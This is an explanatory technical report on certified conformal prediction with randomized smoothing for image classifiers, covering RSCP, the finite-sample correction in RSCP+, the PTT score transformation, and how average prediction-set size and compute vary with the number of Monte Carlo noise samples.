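# How Many Random Samples Certified Prediction Sets Need: Monte Carlo Sample Count, Set Size and Compute in Randomized Smoothing

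## What is a certified prediction set, and why does computing one take random samples?

An image classifier normally outputs a single label for a photograph, such as "cat", without indicating how reliable that label is. A prediction set is a list of labels, such as {cat, dog}. A method for making these sets has 90% coverage if the true label is in the set 90% of the time. A certified prediction set has that coverage even when an adversary has slightly altered the photograph before it reaches the classifier. The most general way to compute one is to make many copies of the photograph, add different random noise to each, run them all through the classifier and average the outputs. This method combines conformal prediction, which provides the 90% coverage, with randomized smoothing, a separately developed technique that maintains the coverage when the photograph has been altered.

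### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the outputs of any trained classifier into prediction sets with guaranteed coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the mathematical framework to a 2005 book by Vladimir Vovk and co-authors, and split conformal prediction, the most widely used variant, to a 2002 paper.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) works through the case of image classification. For each possible label, the classifier gives a softmax output between 0 and 1, which is nominally the probability of that label. The method does not require these probabilities to be accurate. The user sets aside, say, 500 labelled images that were not used in training as a calibration set, and computes a nonconformity score for each,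 which is one minus the softmax output of the true label. The score is near 0 if the classifier was confident and right, and near 1 if it was badly wrong.

Next the user sorts the 500 scores from smallest to largest and uses the 451st, about 90% of the way up, as the threshold. In general, for n calibration examples and a coverage target of 1−α, the threshold is the score at position (n+1)(1−α), rounded up. A new image's true label is unknown, so the user computes a score for every candidate label. The prediction set contains each label whose score is at or below the threshold.

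The guarantee assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new example were equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this assumption. Under exchangeability, the score of the new image's true label is equally likely to land in any of the 501 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no higher than the 451st calibration score is at least 451/501, just over 90%. This holds however accurate the classifier is. Angelopoulos and Bates also show that if ties are broken at random, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1) for n calibration images, or 0.2 percentage points for 500.

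A better classifier produces smaller sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were pure noise, each set would be a random selection of labels, just large enough to contain the true one 90% of the time. Such sets would be valid but useless, so researchers compare methods by average set size, also called efficiency. The worst possible result is the trivial set, which contains every label.

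The 90% is also an average over images and over draws of the calibration set, so coverage can be well below 90% for a hard class and above it for an easy one. The one-minus-softmax score is prone to this unevenness. A common alternative, the adaptive score, reduces it by adding up the softmax outputs from the most likely label down to the candidate label. Both scores lie between 0 and 1.

Papers differ in the sign of the score they use. Some use a nonconformity score, where low means a good fit and a label stays in the set if its score is at or below the threshold. Others use a conformity score, where high means a good fit and a label stays in if its score is at or above the threshold, so making a set more cautious means lowering the threshold instead of raising it. Both conventions give the same sets. This report uses nonconformity scores from here on.

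### How a small change to the input breaks the guarantee

Exchangeability fails when someone alters the test image but not the calibration images. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make the classifier err. The attacker raises the true label's nonconformity score above a threshold that was computed only from clean images.

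Attacks can push coverage far below its target. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) attacked ordinary conformal prediction on three standard image collections with a 90% coverage target. With the one-minus-softmax score, coverage fell to 27% on CIFAR-10 (small pictures, ten labels), 29% on CIFAR-100 (a hundred labels) and 38% on ImageNet (a thousand labels). The perturbations had a Euclidean length of 0.125 on the CIFAR collections and 0.25 on ImageNet. A length of 0.25 is enough to shift a thousand pixels by about 2 steps out of 255, and the ImageNet pictures used had about 50,000 pixels.

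*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) defines a stronger requirement called robust coverage, which is coverage of at least 1−α for any perturbed input within a stated set around the clean one. For images, this set is usually the ball of radius r, which contains all images within Euclidean distance r of the clean one. The user fixes r in advance. At test time, the user has only the image that arrived and cannot tell whether it has been altered.

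Suppose we know a number M such that no perturbation of length r or less can raise any label's score by more than M. We can then restore the 90% guarantee by raising the threshold by M. If the true label's score on the clean image was at or below the old threshold, its score on the altered image is at or below the new one. The new set therefore contains the true label whenever the ordinary set would have contained it on the clean image, so the guarantee holds for any attack of length r or less.

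M is hard to find. For a raw neural network, an invisible change to the input can move the true label's score across most of its range, which is what the attacks exploit. Programs that analyse a network's internals can bound the change in score, but *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) describes them as limited to simpler models and small radii.

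### Randomized smoothing

The solution is to replace the score with one that cannot change much when the input changes slightly. This smoothed score is the average score of the input over all possible draws of Gaussian noise of strength σ, added independently to every pixel value. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the first tight guarantee for Gaussian smoothing and used the smoothed score to certify a classifier's single predicted label. The paper's intuition is that the random noise is much larger than the adversary's perturbation and drowns it out. Two pictures a short distance apart produce noisy copies that overlap almost entirely, so the two averages are taken over nearly the same pictures.

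How nearly can be stated exactly. Write Φ for the standard normal distribution function, so that Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. If the smoothed score of some label is p at one input and p′ at another input a distance r away, then

|Φ⁻¹(p′) − Φ⁻¹(p)| ≤ r/σ.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, proved this for every function with values between 0 and 1. They identified the function whose average, currently p, rises fastest as the input moves in a given direction. That function is 0 on one side of a flat plane and 1 on the other, with the plane at right angles to the movement. Its smoothed score is the probability that the noisy input lands on the side where the function is 1. This probability equals Φ(z), where z is how far the input lies beyond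 the plane, in units of σ (negative if it has not reached the plane). Moving the input by r changes z by r/σ. No other function with the same average has an average that rises faster, so for all of them the same move raises Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed score by at most r/σ.

This argument holds for any network architecture, size or training method, which makes smoothing the most general way to obtain a certificate. Cohen and colleagues showed that a linear classifier reaches the bound, so it cannot be improved without further information.

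Under the bound that uses Φ⁻¹, a smoothed score can move most in the middle of the 0-to-1 scale and less towards the ends. With r/σ = 0.5, a score of 0.50 can rise to 0.69, one of 0.90 only to 0.96, and one of 0.01 only to 0.03. Salman and colleagues also derive a cruder bound that allows the same movement everywhere, √(2/π) times r/σ, or about 0.40 here. Under that bound a score of 0.50 could rise to 0.90, so a method built on it would have to keep many more labels.

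### RSCP: raising the threshold by r/σ

Gendler and colleagues put the pieces together in a method they named Randomly Smoothed Conformal Prediction, or RSCP, published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2022. It runs as follows:

1. Smooth the nonconformity score of every calibration example and apply Φ⁻¹ to the result.
2. Find the threshold in the usual conformal way, from the sorted list of these transformed scores.
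3. Add r/σ to the threshold.
4. For a new input, smooth and transform the score of every candidate label, and keep the labels at or below the raised threshold.

The missing number M is the r/σ in the third step. On the ordinary scale, a threshold t becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(t) + r/σ). Papers that use conformity scores describe the same method but lower the threshold by r/σ.

In the experiments, RSCP's coverage stayed slightly above 90% on all three image collections under an attack designed for smoothed classifiers. Gendler and colleagues also tested a version with smoothed scores and a classifier trained on noisy images, but without the raised threshold. Its coverage was 87% on both CIFAR collections and 88% on ImageNet, so most of the recovery came from the noise. The raised threshold adds the last few percentage points of coverage and, more importantly, a proof that also covers attacks not yet invented.

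A larger σ lowers r/σ, so the threshold has to rise less, but the added noise also makes images harder to classify. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy on unattacked images fell from 90% without noise to 75% at σ = 0.25 and 48% at σ = 1. Gendler and colleagues found that setting σ to twice the radius, or r/σ = 0.5, worked well on all their datasets. The classifier also needs training on noisy images to keep the sets small. When the researchers smoothed a classifier trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images, the sets were valid but contained nine of the ten labels on average.

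### An example with three labels

Take a classifier with three labels (cat, dog and deer) and the same ratio, r/σ = 0.5. Suppose that calibration produced a threshold of 0.50 on the ordinary scale, and that the exact smoothed nonconformity scores for an incoming picture are 0.20 for cat, 0.55 for dog and 0.85 for deer. (The numbers are invented. They suit the adaptive score, which adds up softmax outputs as it goes down the list, so there is no reason for them to sum to anything in particular.)

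Ordinary conformal prediction compares the scores with a threshold of 0.50 and returns {cat}. The certified set needs a higher threshold. Since Φ⁻¹(0.50) is 0, the raised threshold is Φ(0 + 0.5), or about 0.69. Dog now qualifies, so the certified set is {cat, dog}.

The same result comes from asking what the picture might have looked like before anyone touched it. Running the bound backwards gives the lowest score each label could have had on the clean picture:

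| Label | Score of the picture received | Lowest possible score of the clean picture | In the ordinary set (threshold 0.50) | In the certified set (threshold 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.20 | 0.09 | yes | yes |
| Dog | 0.55 | 0.35 | no | yes |
| Deer | 0.85 | 0.70 | no | no |

If this is an altered picture of a dog, the clean version may have scored as low as 0.35 for dog, well within the original threshold. Dropping dog would then lose a true label that the ordinary set had included. Deer can safely be dropped, because no perturbation of length r could have raised its score from 0.50 or below to 0.85.

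### Where the random samples come in

The smoothed scores, treated as known so far, are never known exactly, because each is an average over every possible pattern of noise. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual ImageNet size, has about 150,000 numbers, each with its own noise, and there is no formula for averaging a neural network's output over all those patterns. Cohen and colleagues say that exact computation is impossible for a neural network.

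The remaining option is Monte Carlo estimation, which averages over random draws. It draws N patterns of noise, adds each to the input, runs the N noisy copies through the classifier, and averages each label's N scores. Each copy takes one forward pass, meaning one run of a picture through the network. A single pass gives the scores of all labels together, so the extra compute at prediction time depends on the sample count N and is the same number of passes for a thousand labels as for ten.

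Gendler and colleagues used N = 256 on the CIFAR collections and N = 64 on ImageNet, where their graphics card's memory was the limit. Making one CIFAR-10 prediction set took 0.02 seconds with ordinary conformal prediction. With RSCP, it took 4.9 seconds when the card processed the copies one at a time and 0.03 seconds when it processed them in a batch. On ImageNet, the corresponding times were 0.10, 1.1 and 0.44 seconds. Batching avoids much of the extra time when the images are small and the card has spare capacity, but it helps less as the model or images get larger.

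Other uses of smoothing have needed far more samples. To certify a single label, Cohen and colleagues ran the model on 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on 2019 hardware. The number has since fallen, but in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) still give 2,000 passes per input as typical for such certificates and judge that they often need too much compute to deploy.

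When N is small, the average over N copies is a rough estimate of the exact score. RSCP as first published treated this estimate as the exact score, which left a gap in its guarantee. Yan, Romano and Weng identified and closed that gap in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024). One way to close such a gap is a finite-sample correction, a safety margin that accounts for the error from using only N copies. This margin widens as N falls, and Zargarbashi and colleagues observe in their 2025 paper that the sets also grow quickly.

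In the three-label example, deer's exact score is 0.85 and the raised threshold is 0.69, so a method that knew the exact score would exclude deer. Suppose N is small enough that the estimate could be off by 0.2 in either direction. An estimate of 0.85 is then compatible with a true score of 0.65, which is below the threshold, so a method that must not lose the true label has to keep deer. The set becomes all three labels, {cat, dog, deer}, even without allowing for errors in the threshold. Enough additional copies would narrow the margin until the method could exclude deer, but each copy requires another forward pass.

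## Does estimating the smoothed score from a finite sample break the guarantee?

The coverage guarantee holds for unaltered pictures with any number of noisy copies, even one, but it fails for altered pictures unless the method corrects for the estimation error.

### The gap in RSCP's proof

Gendler and colleagues proved robust coverage for exact smoothed scores, but RSCP uses estimates. The "finite-sample coverage guarantee" in the paper's abstract refers to the finite set of calibration images, not the noise samples. The researchers named a bound on the approximation error as an interesting direction for future work. Two years later, Yan and colleagues, a team that included two of the four original authors, pointed out that without such a bound the guarantee does not apply to RSCP as people run it.

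The proof relies on the fact that a perturbation of length r can raise Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed score by at most r/σ. This bound holds for the exact smoothed score but not for finite-sample estimates, because two estimates made with fresh noise differ even when the image is unchanged.

An extreme case shows that coverage can drop below its target. Suppose a classifier has two labels with a straight boundary between them, and outputs only 0 or 1. Every clean picture lies almost exactly the same distance from the boundary, and 9% of its noisy copies land on the wrong side, so the exact score of the true label is 0.09. An attacker who pushes the picture towards the boundary, with r/σ = 0.5, raises that score to 0.20. RSCP with exact scores keeps its target coverage, because its threshold also rises from 0.09 to 0.20.

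If the same method uses a single noisy copy per picture, the estimated score is 0 for 91% of the calibration pictures and 1 for the rest, so the 90% threshold is 0. Φ⁻¹(0) is minus infinity, so adding 0.5 to it leaves the threshold at 0. The method therefore keeps only labels with an estimate of 0. The true label of an attacked picture has an estimate of 0 with probability 0.80, so coverage is 80% instead of the promised 90%. With ten copies per picture, coverage is about 88%.

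### Why not bound the error of every calibration score?

Users of randomized smoothing normally give each estimate an interval that contains the exact value with high probability. RSCP has no such interval, and Yan and colleagues explain that adding one is difficult because the threshold depends on every calibration example, so the intervals for all of them must hold at once. With 10,000 calibration examples and intervals that each hold with probability 0.999, the chance that all of them hold is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Raising that chance would require far fewer calibration examples or much higher confidence in each interval, and Yan and colleagues warn that either could hurt performance badly.

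This arithmetic rules out 99.9% intervals, but bounding every calibration score can still work with higher-confidence intervals. Zargarbashi and colleagues do this in their 2024 paper by dividing a single allowance for error among all the intervals. For 10,000 intervals to all hold at once with 99.9% confidence, it is enough that each one fails with a probability of at most one in ten million. Under the inequality that Yan and colleagues use (below), such an interval is only about 1.5 times as wide as a 99.9% one. Keeping the width the same would take 2.3 times as many noisy copies.

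Yan and colleagues found a way to avoid even that cost, which was to give up on recovering the exact calibration scores.

### The estimate becomes the score

Conformal prediction works with any score, provided that the calibration and test scores are exchangeable. So the repaired method, which Yan and colleagues call RSCP+, uses the average over N noisy copies as the score itself rather than as an estimate of the exact smoothed score.

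Estimating the smoothed score from a finite sample does not break the guarantee for a clean test picture. The method draws N fresh patterns of noise for each calibration picture and for the test picture, so each score depends only on its own picture, label and noise. If the pictures are independent draws from one source and so are the noise patterns, the scores are independent draws from one distribution, and the usual ranking argument applies. This holds for any N, as long as the user chooses the same N for calibration and testing. The adaptive score was already random, because it includes a random number to break ties.

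Without an adversary, ordinary conformal prediction with estimated scores therefore keeps its 90% coverage for any N, without correction. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, make the same point about a different smoothed score, which stays exchangeable for any number of samples. A small N makes the scores noisier and worse at separating right labels from wrong ones, so the prediction sets may be larger, but they are still valid.

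The adversarial case is harder because the r/σ rule applies to exact scores, while RSCP+ uses estimates. RSCP+ therefore needs a limit on how far the *estimated* score can rise between the clean picture and the altered one. Yan and colleagues derive this limit in three steps: from the clean estimate to the clean exact score, from there to the altered exact score, and then to the altered estimate. They don't have to compute the exact scores, only to know how far an estimate is likely to be from them.

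### Hoeffding's margin

Hoeffding's inequality supplies that distance. It concerns the average of N independent random values that all lie between 0 and 1. The probability that such an average exceeds its expected value by b or more is at most e^(−2Nb²), and the same limit applies to falling short by b or more. Choose a small failure probability β, set e^(−2Nb²) equal to β and solve for b:

b = √( ln(1/β) / (2N) ).

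Yan and colleagues set β to 0.001. With N = 256 the margin is then √(6.91/512), or about 0.116, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. The formula contains nothing about the network, the number of pixels or the number of labels. Because N sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many copies. (The error of 0.2 assumed in the earlier cat, dog and deer example would correspond to about 86 copies.)

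The inequality also requires the noise to be independent of the picture. This is automatic for the clean picture, but for the altered one it is an assumption about the attacker, who could otherwise look at the N noise patterns first and then pick a perturbation for which those patterns give a misleading average. In their 2026 paper, Zargarbashi and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker may know the model's architecture and parameters as well as the clean input, but not the random noise used at test time. The defender draws new noise for every query, after the attacker has committed to a perturbation, so the defender doesn't need to keep one random seed secret forever.

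### The RSCP+ acceptance rule

Write p for the exact smoothed score of the true label on the clean picture and p′ for its exact score on the altered picture. Write p̂ and p̂′ for the corresponding estimates from N copies, and t for the threshold. Yan and colleagues combine four statements:

| Statement | Why it holds | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| p̂ ≤ t | Conformal calibration at level 1−α+2β | at most α − 2β |
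| p ≤ p̂ + b | Hoeffding's inequality on the clean picture | at most β |
| Φ⁻¹(p′) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ | The smoothing bound for exact scores | never |
| p̂′ ≤ p′ + b | Hoeffding's inequality on the altered picture | at most β |

By the union bound, the chance that any of them fails is at most (α − 2β) + β + β, which is α. So with probability at least 1−α they all hold together. In that case p is at most t + b, p′ is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(t + b) + r/σ), and p̂′ exceeds p′ by no more than b. RSCP+ therefore keeps a label whenever its estimated score on the incoming picture is at or below

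Φ( Φ⁻¹(t + b) + r/σ ) + b.

The true label passes this test with probability at least 1−α, which is the robust coverage that RSCP was meant to guarantee. If t + b reaches 1, the smoothing bound is uninformative and every label stays in the prediction set.

Calibrating at 1−α+2β accounts for the two uses of Hoeffding's inequality. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the level rises from 90% to 90.2%. For 500 calibration pictures, that moves the threshold from the 451st sorted score to the 452nd. This will usually make almost no difference, and most of the correction's effect comes from b.

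A smaller β widens the margin but lowers the calibration level. At N = 256, a β of 0.01 would shrink the margin from 0.116 to 0.095 but raise the calibration level to 92%. A β of 0.0001 would keep the level at practically 90% but widen the margin to 0.134. At β = 0.05, the two failure allowances would add up to the whole 10%, so calibration would have to succeed every time, which only a threshold that accepts everything could ensure.

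The union bound here covers two estimates, both for the true label of a single image. Using a larger calibration set or more labels adds no failure terms, whereas a method that puts an interval around every calibration score has to include a failure term for each interval.

The clean estimate p̂ is never computed. If an attacker has altered the picture, the user never sees the clean version and cannot run the model on noisy copies of it. The argument requires only that such an estimate would have been exchangeable with the calibration scores. Yan and colleagues also describe a variant that replaces Hoeffding's inequality with the empirical Bernstein inequality, whose margin narrows when the N individual scores vary little. Measuring that variation requires having the scores, so the variant works only for the picture that actually arrived, and the clean estimate still requires Hoeffding's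 inequality.

The Bernstein margin is √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3(N−1)), where V is the variance of the N scores. If their standard deviation is 0.1, the margin is 0.094 at N = 256, compared with 0.116 for Hoeffding's, and 0.010 at N = 4096, compared with 0.029. It can be larger than Hoeffding's when the scores vary widely. Yan and colleagues found that the Bernstein margin helped little on the two CIFAR datasets but could help a lot on ImageNet. Later methods use even tighter intervals, such as the Clopper-Pearson interval for yes-or-no outcomes.

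### Cat, dog and deer again

The three-label example can now do without its invented error of 0.2. The ratio r/σ is 0.5 and the threshold t is 0.50, this time computed from estimated calibration scores at the 90.2% level. Suppose for simplicity that the estimates for the incoming picture come out equal to the exact scores, which were 0.20 for cat, 0.55 for dog and 0.85 for deer. With β = 0.001 and N = 256, the calculation runs as follows:

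1. Add the margin to the threshold: 0.50 + 0.116 = 0.616.
2. Allow for the attacker: Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.616) + 0.5) = Φ(0.295 + 0.5) = 0.787.
3. Add the margin again: 0.787 + 0.116 = 0.903.

Deer's 0.85 is below 0.903, so deer enters the set. More copies bring the cutoff down:

| Copies per picture (N) | Margin b | Cutoff | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.186 | above 1 | cat, dog, deer |
| 256 | 0.116 | 0.90 | cat, dog, deer |
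| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.80 | cat, dog |
| 4,096 | 0.029 | 0.75 | cat, dog |
| no limit | 0 | 0.69 | cat, dog |

Deer drops out of the prediction set at about 465 copies. In a real run its estimated score would vary around 0.85, but at 1,024 copies the standard deviation is at most about 0.011, so an estimate as low as 0.80 would be very unlikely. Using 4,096 copies takes four times as many forward passes and wouldn't shrink the set for this picture, though it could for another picture on which some wrong label scored 0.77.

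With only 100 copies, the cutoff is above 1. No score can exceed 1, so the set is trivial for every picture. The same thing happens with more copies if the threshold is higher. At N = 256 and r/σ = 0.5, any t above about 0.64 puts the cutoff over 1. A classifier that often errs on noisy pictures can easily have such a threshold at the 90% level, and Yan and colleagues got only trivial sets when they ran RSCP+ with these settings and the original scores on CIFAR-10.

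### What the sample count can and cannot change

With the correction, robust coverage is at least 90% for any N, including 100 and 4,096. A small N gives large, possibly useless sets. Actual coverage tends to rise as N falls because the cutoff rises, and it reaches 100% if every set contains all the labels.

Without the correction, the robust guarantee holds only as N goes to infinity. As N grows, the estimates approach the exact scores, b shrinks to zero, and the RSCP+ cutoff approaches the RSCP cutoff. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe uncorrected RSCP sets as "only asymptotically valid". This asymptotic result doesn't guarantee 90% coverage at any finite N, and a user can't tell from it how close coverage is to 90% with 256 or 10,000 copies.

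This matters when comparing published set sizes, because some papers report corrected sets and others uncorrected ones. The 2024 paper by Zargarbashi and colleagues that introduced the smoothing method CAS corrected its CIFAR-10 results, but Zargarbashi and Bojchevski note that its results for ImageNet and a graph dataset were uncorrected. Uncorrected sets can appear to need very few samples. When Zargarbashi and Bojchevski cut CAS to around ten copies per CIFAR-10 picture without correcting for the small sample, the average set grew only slightly, though they call such a sample count unrealistic. The experiment suggests that most of the growth in certified sets at low N comes from the safety margin, and much less from noise in the estimates.

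A robust guarantee can also hold at finite N without this kind of correction. Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) obtain one from a single noisy copy, with no margin, by applying the smoothing bound to something other than the individual score.

### Uncorrected RSCP under attack

In practice, RSCP without the correction has held up well. Yan and colleagues tested it with SmoothAdv, an attack that Salman and colleagues designed for smoothed classifiers, at the same perturbation lengths as in the original experiments. They averaged over 50 random splits of the data into calibration and test pictures:

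| Image collection | Coverage, one-minus-softmax score | Coverage, adaptive score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.4% | 93.5% |
| ImageNet | 94.1% | 95.4% |

Every figure is well above the 90% target, and the standard deviation across the splits was below half a percentage point. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), from a separate group, also describes RSCP's results as empirically sound but its formal guarantee as invalid.

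These numbers are good evidence that RSCP resists SmoothAdv on three image collections. They do not prove robust coverage, which has to hold for every perturbation of length r or less, including those SmoothAdv did not find. A failed attack may only mean that the attack was too weak. Zargarbashi and colleagues recall that stronger or better-adapted attacks later got around many defences that had rested on experiments alone. A certificate is supposed to protect against such later attacks too, so it loses most of its value if it also depends on experiments.

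The missing correction did no visible harm here, probably because RSCP raises its threshold enough to handle a classifier whose smoothed score rises as fast as is mathematically possible. The attacks on these trained networks evidently raised the true labels' scores by less than that, which left several percentage points of spare coverage to absorb the estimation error. Another network, dataset or attack may not leave the same margin, and the straight-boundary classifier described earlier leaves none.

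## How fast does the average set shrink as samples are added?

Adding noisy copies of each image shrinks the average prediction set quickly when there are only a few hundred copies, and slowly beyond about a thousand. Yan and colleagues first measured this clearly in the paper that introduced RSCP+. On ImageNet, increasing the number of copies from 128 to 1,024 shrank the average set from all 1,000 labels to about 10. On CIFAR-10, increasing it from 1,024 to 4,096 shrank the average set by only about a seventh of a label.

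### How the measurements worked

Every run used RSCP+ with a 90% coverage target, β = 0.001 and the one-minus-softmax score. The radius r was 0.125 on the two CIFAR datasets and 0.25 on ImageNet, with r/σ fixed at 0.5. Yan and colleagues randomly split the labelled images into calibration and test halves, computed the average prediction set size on the test half, and repeated this 50 times. Each half had 4,750 images for the CIFAR datasets and 24,750 for ImageNet.

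With 256 copies, RSCP+ alone returned every label for every image on all three datasets, using either the one-minus-softmax score or the adaptive score. To get useful sets, the paper changes the score with a step called the Post-Training Transformation (PTT).

### PTT: making the score nearly yes-or-no

PTT needs another 500 labelled pictures, separate from the calibration set. It works on each noisy copy before any averaging:

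1. Compute the label's one-minus-softmax score on that copy.
2. Find where this score ranks among the scores of the true labels of the 500 extra pictures, and divide the rank by 500. The result, u, lies between 0 and 1. A u of 0.9 means that the label fits worse than 90% of those true labels did.
3. Replace u with 1/(1 + e^(−(u − 0.9)/T)), where T = 1/400.

The formula in the last step is a steep S-shaped curve that turns a u of 0.89 into 0.02, 0.90 into 0.50 and 0.91 into 0.98. Almost every copy therefore scores close to 0 or 1, so the average over N copies is roughly the share of copies on which the label looks worse than 90% of true labels do.

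PTT helps because it leaves few labels with scores just above the threshold, so RSCP+ can raise the threshold a long way without admitting many more. The noise-trained CIFAR-10 classifier is right only about three times in four at σ = 0.25, so without PTT, a threshold that admits 90% of true labels has to sit far up among the high scores, where the wrong labels are. With PTT, a true label near the threshold passes on some noisy copies and fails on others, which should put the threshold nearer the middle of the scale. Most wrong labels fail on nearly every copy, so their scores average close to 1.

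Yan and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, raising the threshold to allow for the attacker added 0.63 labels to the average set with the original score and 0.31 with PTT. They used RSCP without the finite-sample correction because the corrected sets were trivial without PTT.

The coverage guarantee still holds after the transformation. The scores stay between 0 and 1, as the smoothing bound and Hoeffding's inequality require, and they stay exchangeable because the calibration and test images go through the same transformation. The extra computation added about 10% to the time needed to compute scores on CIFAR-10, and it does not grow with the size of the network.

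PTT can't help in every case. For a simple problem with one-dimensional inputs and two classes, Yan and colleagues proved that a score that steps sharply from 0 to 1 at the right place gives the lowest density of scores near the threshold that any increasing score can achieve. They also built an artificial score for which PTT increased the average set size from 0.525 to 0.529 labels. On the image collections, PTT usually made the sets much smaller. But on ImageNet, with the one-minus-softmax score and Hoeffding's margin, the RSCP+ sets at 256 copies still contained all 1,000 labels.

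### The measured set sizes

With PTT in place, Yan and colleagues varied the sample count and obtained these average set sizes:

| Copies per picture (N) | CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | ImageNet (1,000 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | not measured | 39.95 | 1000 |
| 256 | 2.294 | 26.06 | 59.12 |
| 512 | 2.094 | 13.60 | 19.68 |
| 1,024 | 1.954 | 12.43 | 10.34 |
| 2,048 | 1.867 | not measured | not measured |
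| 4,096 | 1.816 | not measured | not measured |

The ImageNet column seems to come from the RSCP+ variant that uses the empirical Bernstein margin for the test image. Yan and colleagues report the same 59.12 for that variant elsewhere in the paper, whereas PTT with Hoeffding's margin alone gave 1,000 labels at 256 copies. The CIFAR figures match the version with Hoeffding's margin.

On CIFAR-10, the average set shrinks smoothly, by less at each step. On the other two datasets, it shrinks steeply at first, and on ImageNet, going from 128 to 256 samples turns useless sets into usable ones. The smooth decline and the steep drops are different effects, and the CIFAR-10 curve is easier to explain.

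### Diminishing returns

The Hoeffding margin b shrinks as 1/√N, so going from 256 to 1,024 copies halves it, from 0.116 to 0.058. That saves 0.34 labels on CIFAR-10. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 halves the margin again and saves 0.14. The saving per pass falls much faster than the saving per doubling, because each doubling also costs twice as many passes as the one before. The last column below follows from the published averages:

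| Increase in N | Extra passes per picture | Labels saved | Labels saved per 1,000 extra passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 to 512 | 256 | 0.200 | 0.78 |
| 512 to 1,024 | 512 | 0.140 | 0.27 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 1,024 | 0.087 | 0.085 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 2,048 | 0.051 | 0.025 |

A pass spent on the last doubling buys about a thirtieth of what a pass spent on the first one does.

Yan and colleagues don't say how small the average set would get with unlimited copies, but their averages allow an estimate. Suppose the average size is F + c/√N, where N is the number of copies, F is the size that would remain with exact scores, and c/√N is the part due to the margin. The averages at 2,048 and 4,096 copies then give c ≈ 7.9 and F ≈ 1.69. So at 4,096 copies, limited sampling accounts for only about 0.12 of the 1.816 labels, and getting within 0.05 labels of F would take about 25,000 copies.

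The formula is only approximate. Fitted to earlier pairs of points, it gives floors that rise from left to right along the curve (1.61, 1.62 and 1.66), so the true floor is probably a little above 1.69. RSCP with PTT and no correction, which RSCP+ approaches as N grows, averaged 1.779 labels on attacked pictures. The attack and the remaining noise in the estimates could both enlarge those sets slightly, so the floor for clean pictures seems likely to be between 1.69 and 1.78.

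### What the floor consists of

Yan and colleagues split the floor, an uncorrected average of 1.779 labels per set, into two parts. Ordinary conformal prediction with the smoothed PTT score, which makes no allowance for an attacker, needs 1.468 labels because the classifier gets noisy images wrong too often for a single label to reach 90% coverage. The other 0.311 labels, less than a fifth of the total, come from raising the threshold by r/σ to make the sets robust at a radius of 0.125.

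A loose certificate might account for some of the increase in set size that comes with robustness. Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024) point out that RSCP's bound uses only the mean of the noisy scores and ignores their distribution, which makes the sets larger than necessary. PTT probably already removes much of this excess, because when almost all scores are 0 or 1, their mean nearly determines their distribution.

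More samples cannot shrink the average set below a floor, and that floor rises quickly with the radius. When Yan and colleagues doubled both the radius and the noise on CIFAR-10, the uncorrected sets grew from an average of 1.78 labels to 2.58. Doubling both again increased the average to 4.22.

Skipping the correction to get smaller sets is riskier with PTT than without it, because PTT removes most of the spare coverage that in practice protected uncorrected RSCP from estimation error. Under the SmoothAdv attack, coverage on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.5% with the original score to 90.9% with PTT, and on ImageNet it fell from 94.1% to 90.5%.

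On the larger collections, the uncorrected sets with PTT averaged 10.78 labels (CIFAR-100) and 8.52 labels (ImageNet), again on attacked pictures. RSCP+ at 1,024 copies averaged 12.43 and 10.34. On all three collections, about a thousand copies bring the certified sets to within roughly 20% of the uncorrected size. Below a thousand copies, the results differ much more between collections.

### Why every label gets in when N is small

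The average size does not keep following 1/√N as N falls. At some point the cutoff passes 1, the highest score possible, and every set becomes trivial at once. Setting the RSCP+ cutoff, Φ( Φ⁻¹(t + b) + r/σ ) + b, equal to 1 and solving for t gives the highest calibration threshold that the method can tolerate:

t = Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − b) − r/σ ) − b.

For 256 copies and r/σ = 0.5, the steps are:

1. Subtract the margin from 1: 1 − 0.116 = 0.884.
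2. Apply Φ⁻¹ and allow for the attacker: 1.194 − 0.5 = 0.694.
3. Go back to the ordinary scale: Φ(0.694) = 0.756.
4. Subtract the margin again: 0.756 − 0.116 = 0.640.

The same calculation for other sample counts gives:

| Copies per picture (N) | Margin b | Every label gets in if the threshold exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.164 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 0.116 | 0.64 |
| 512 | 0.082 | 0.73 |
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.80 |
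| 2,048 | 0.041 | 0.85 |
| 4,096 | 0.029 | 0.89 |

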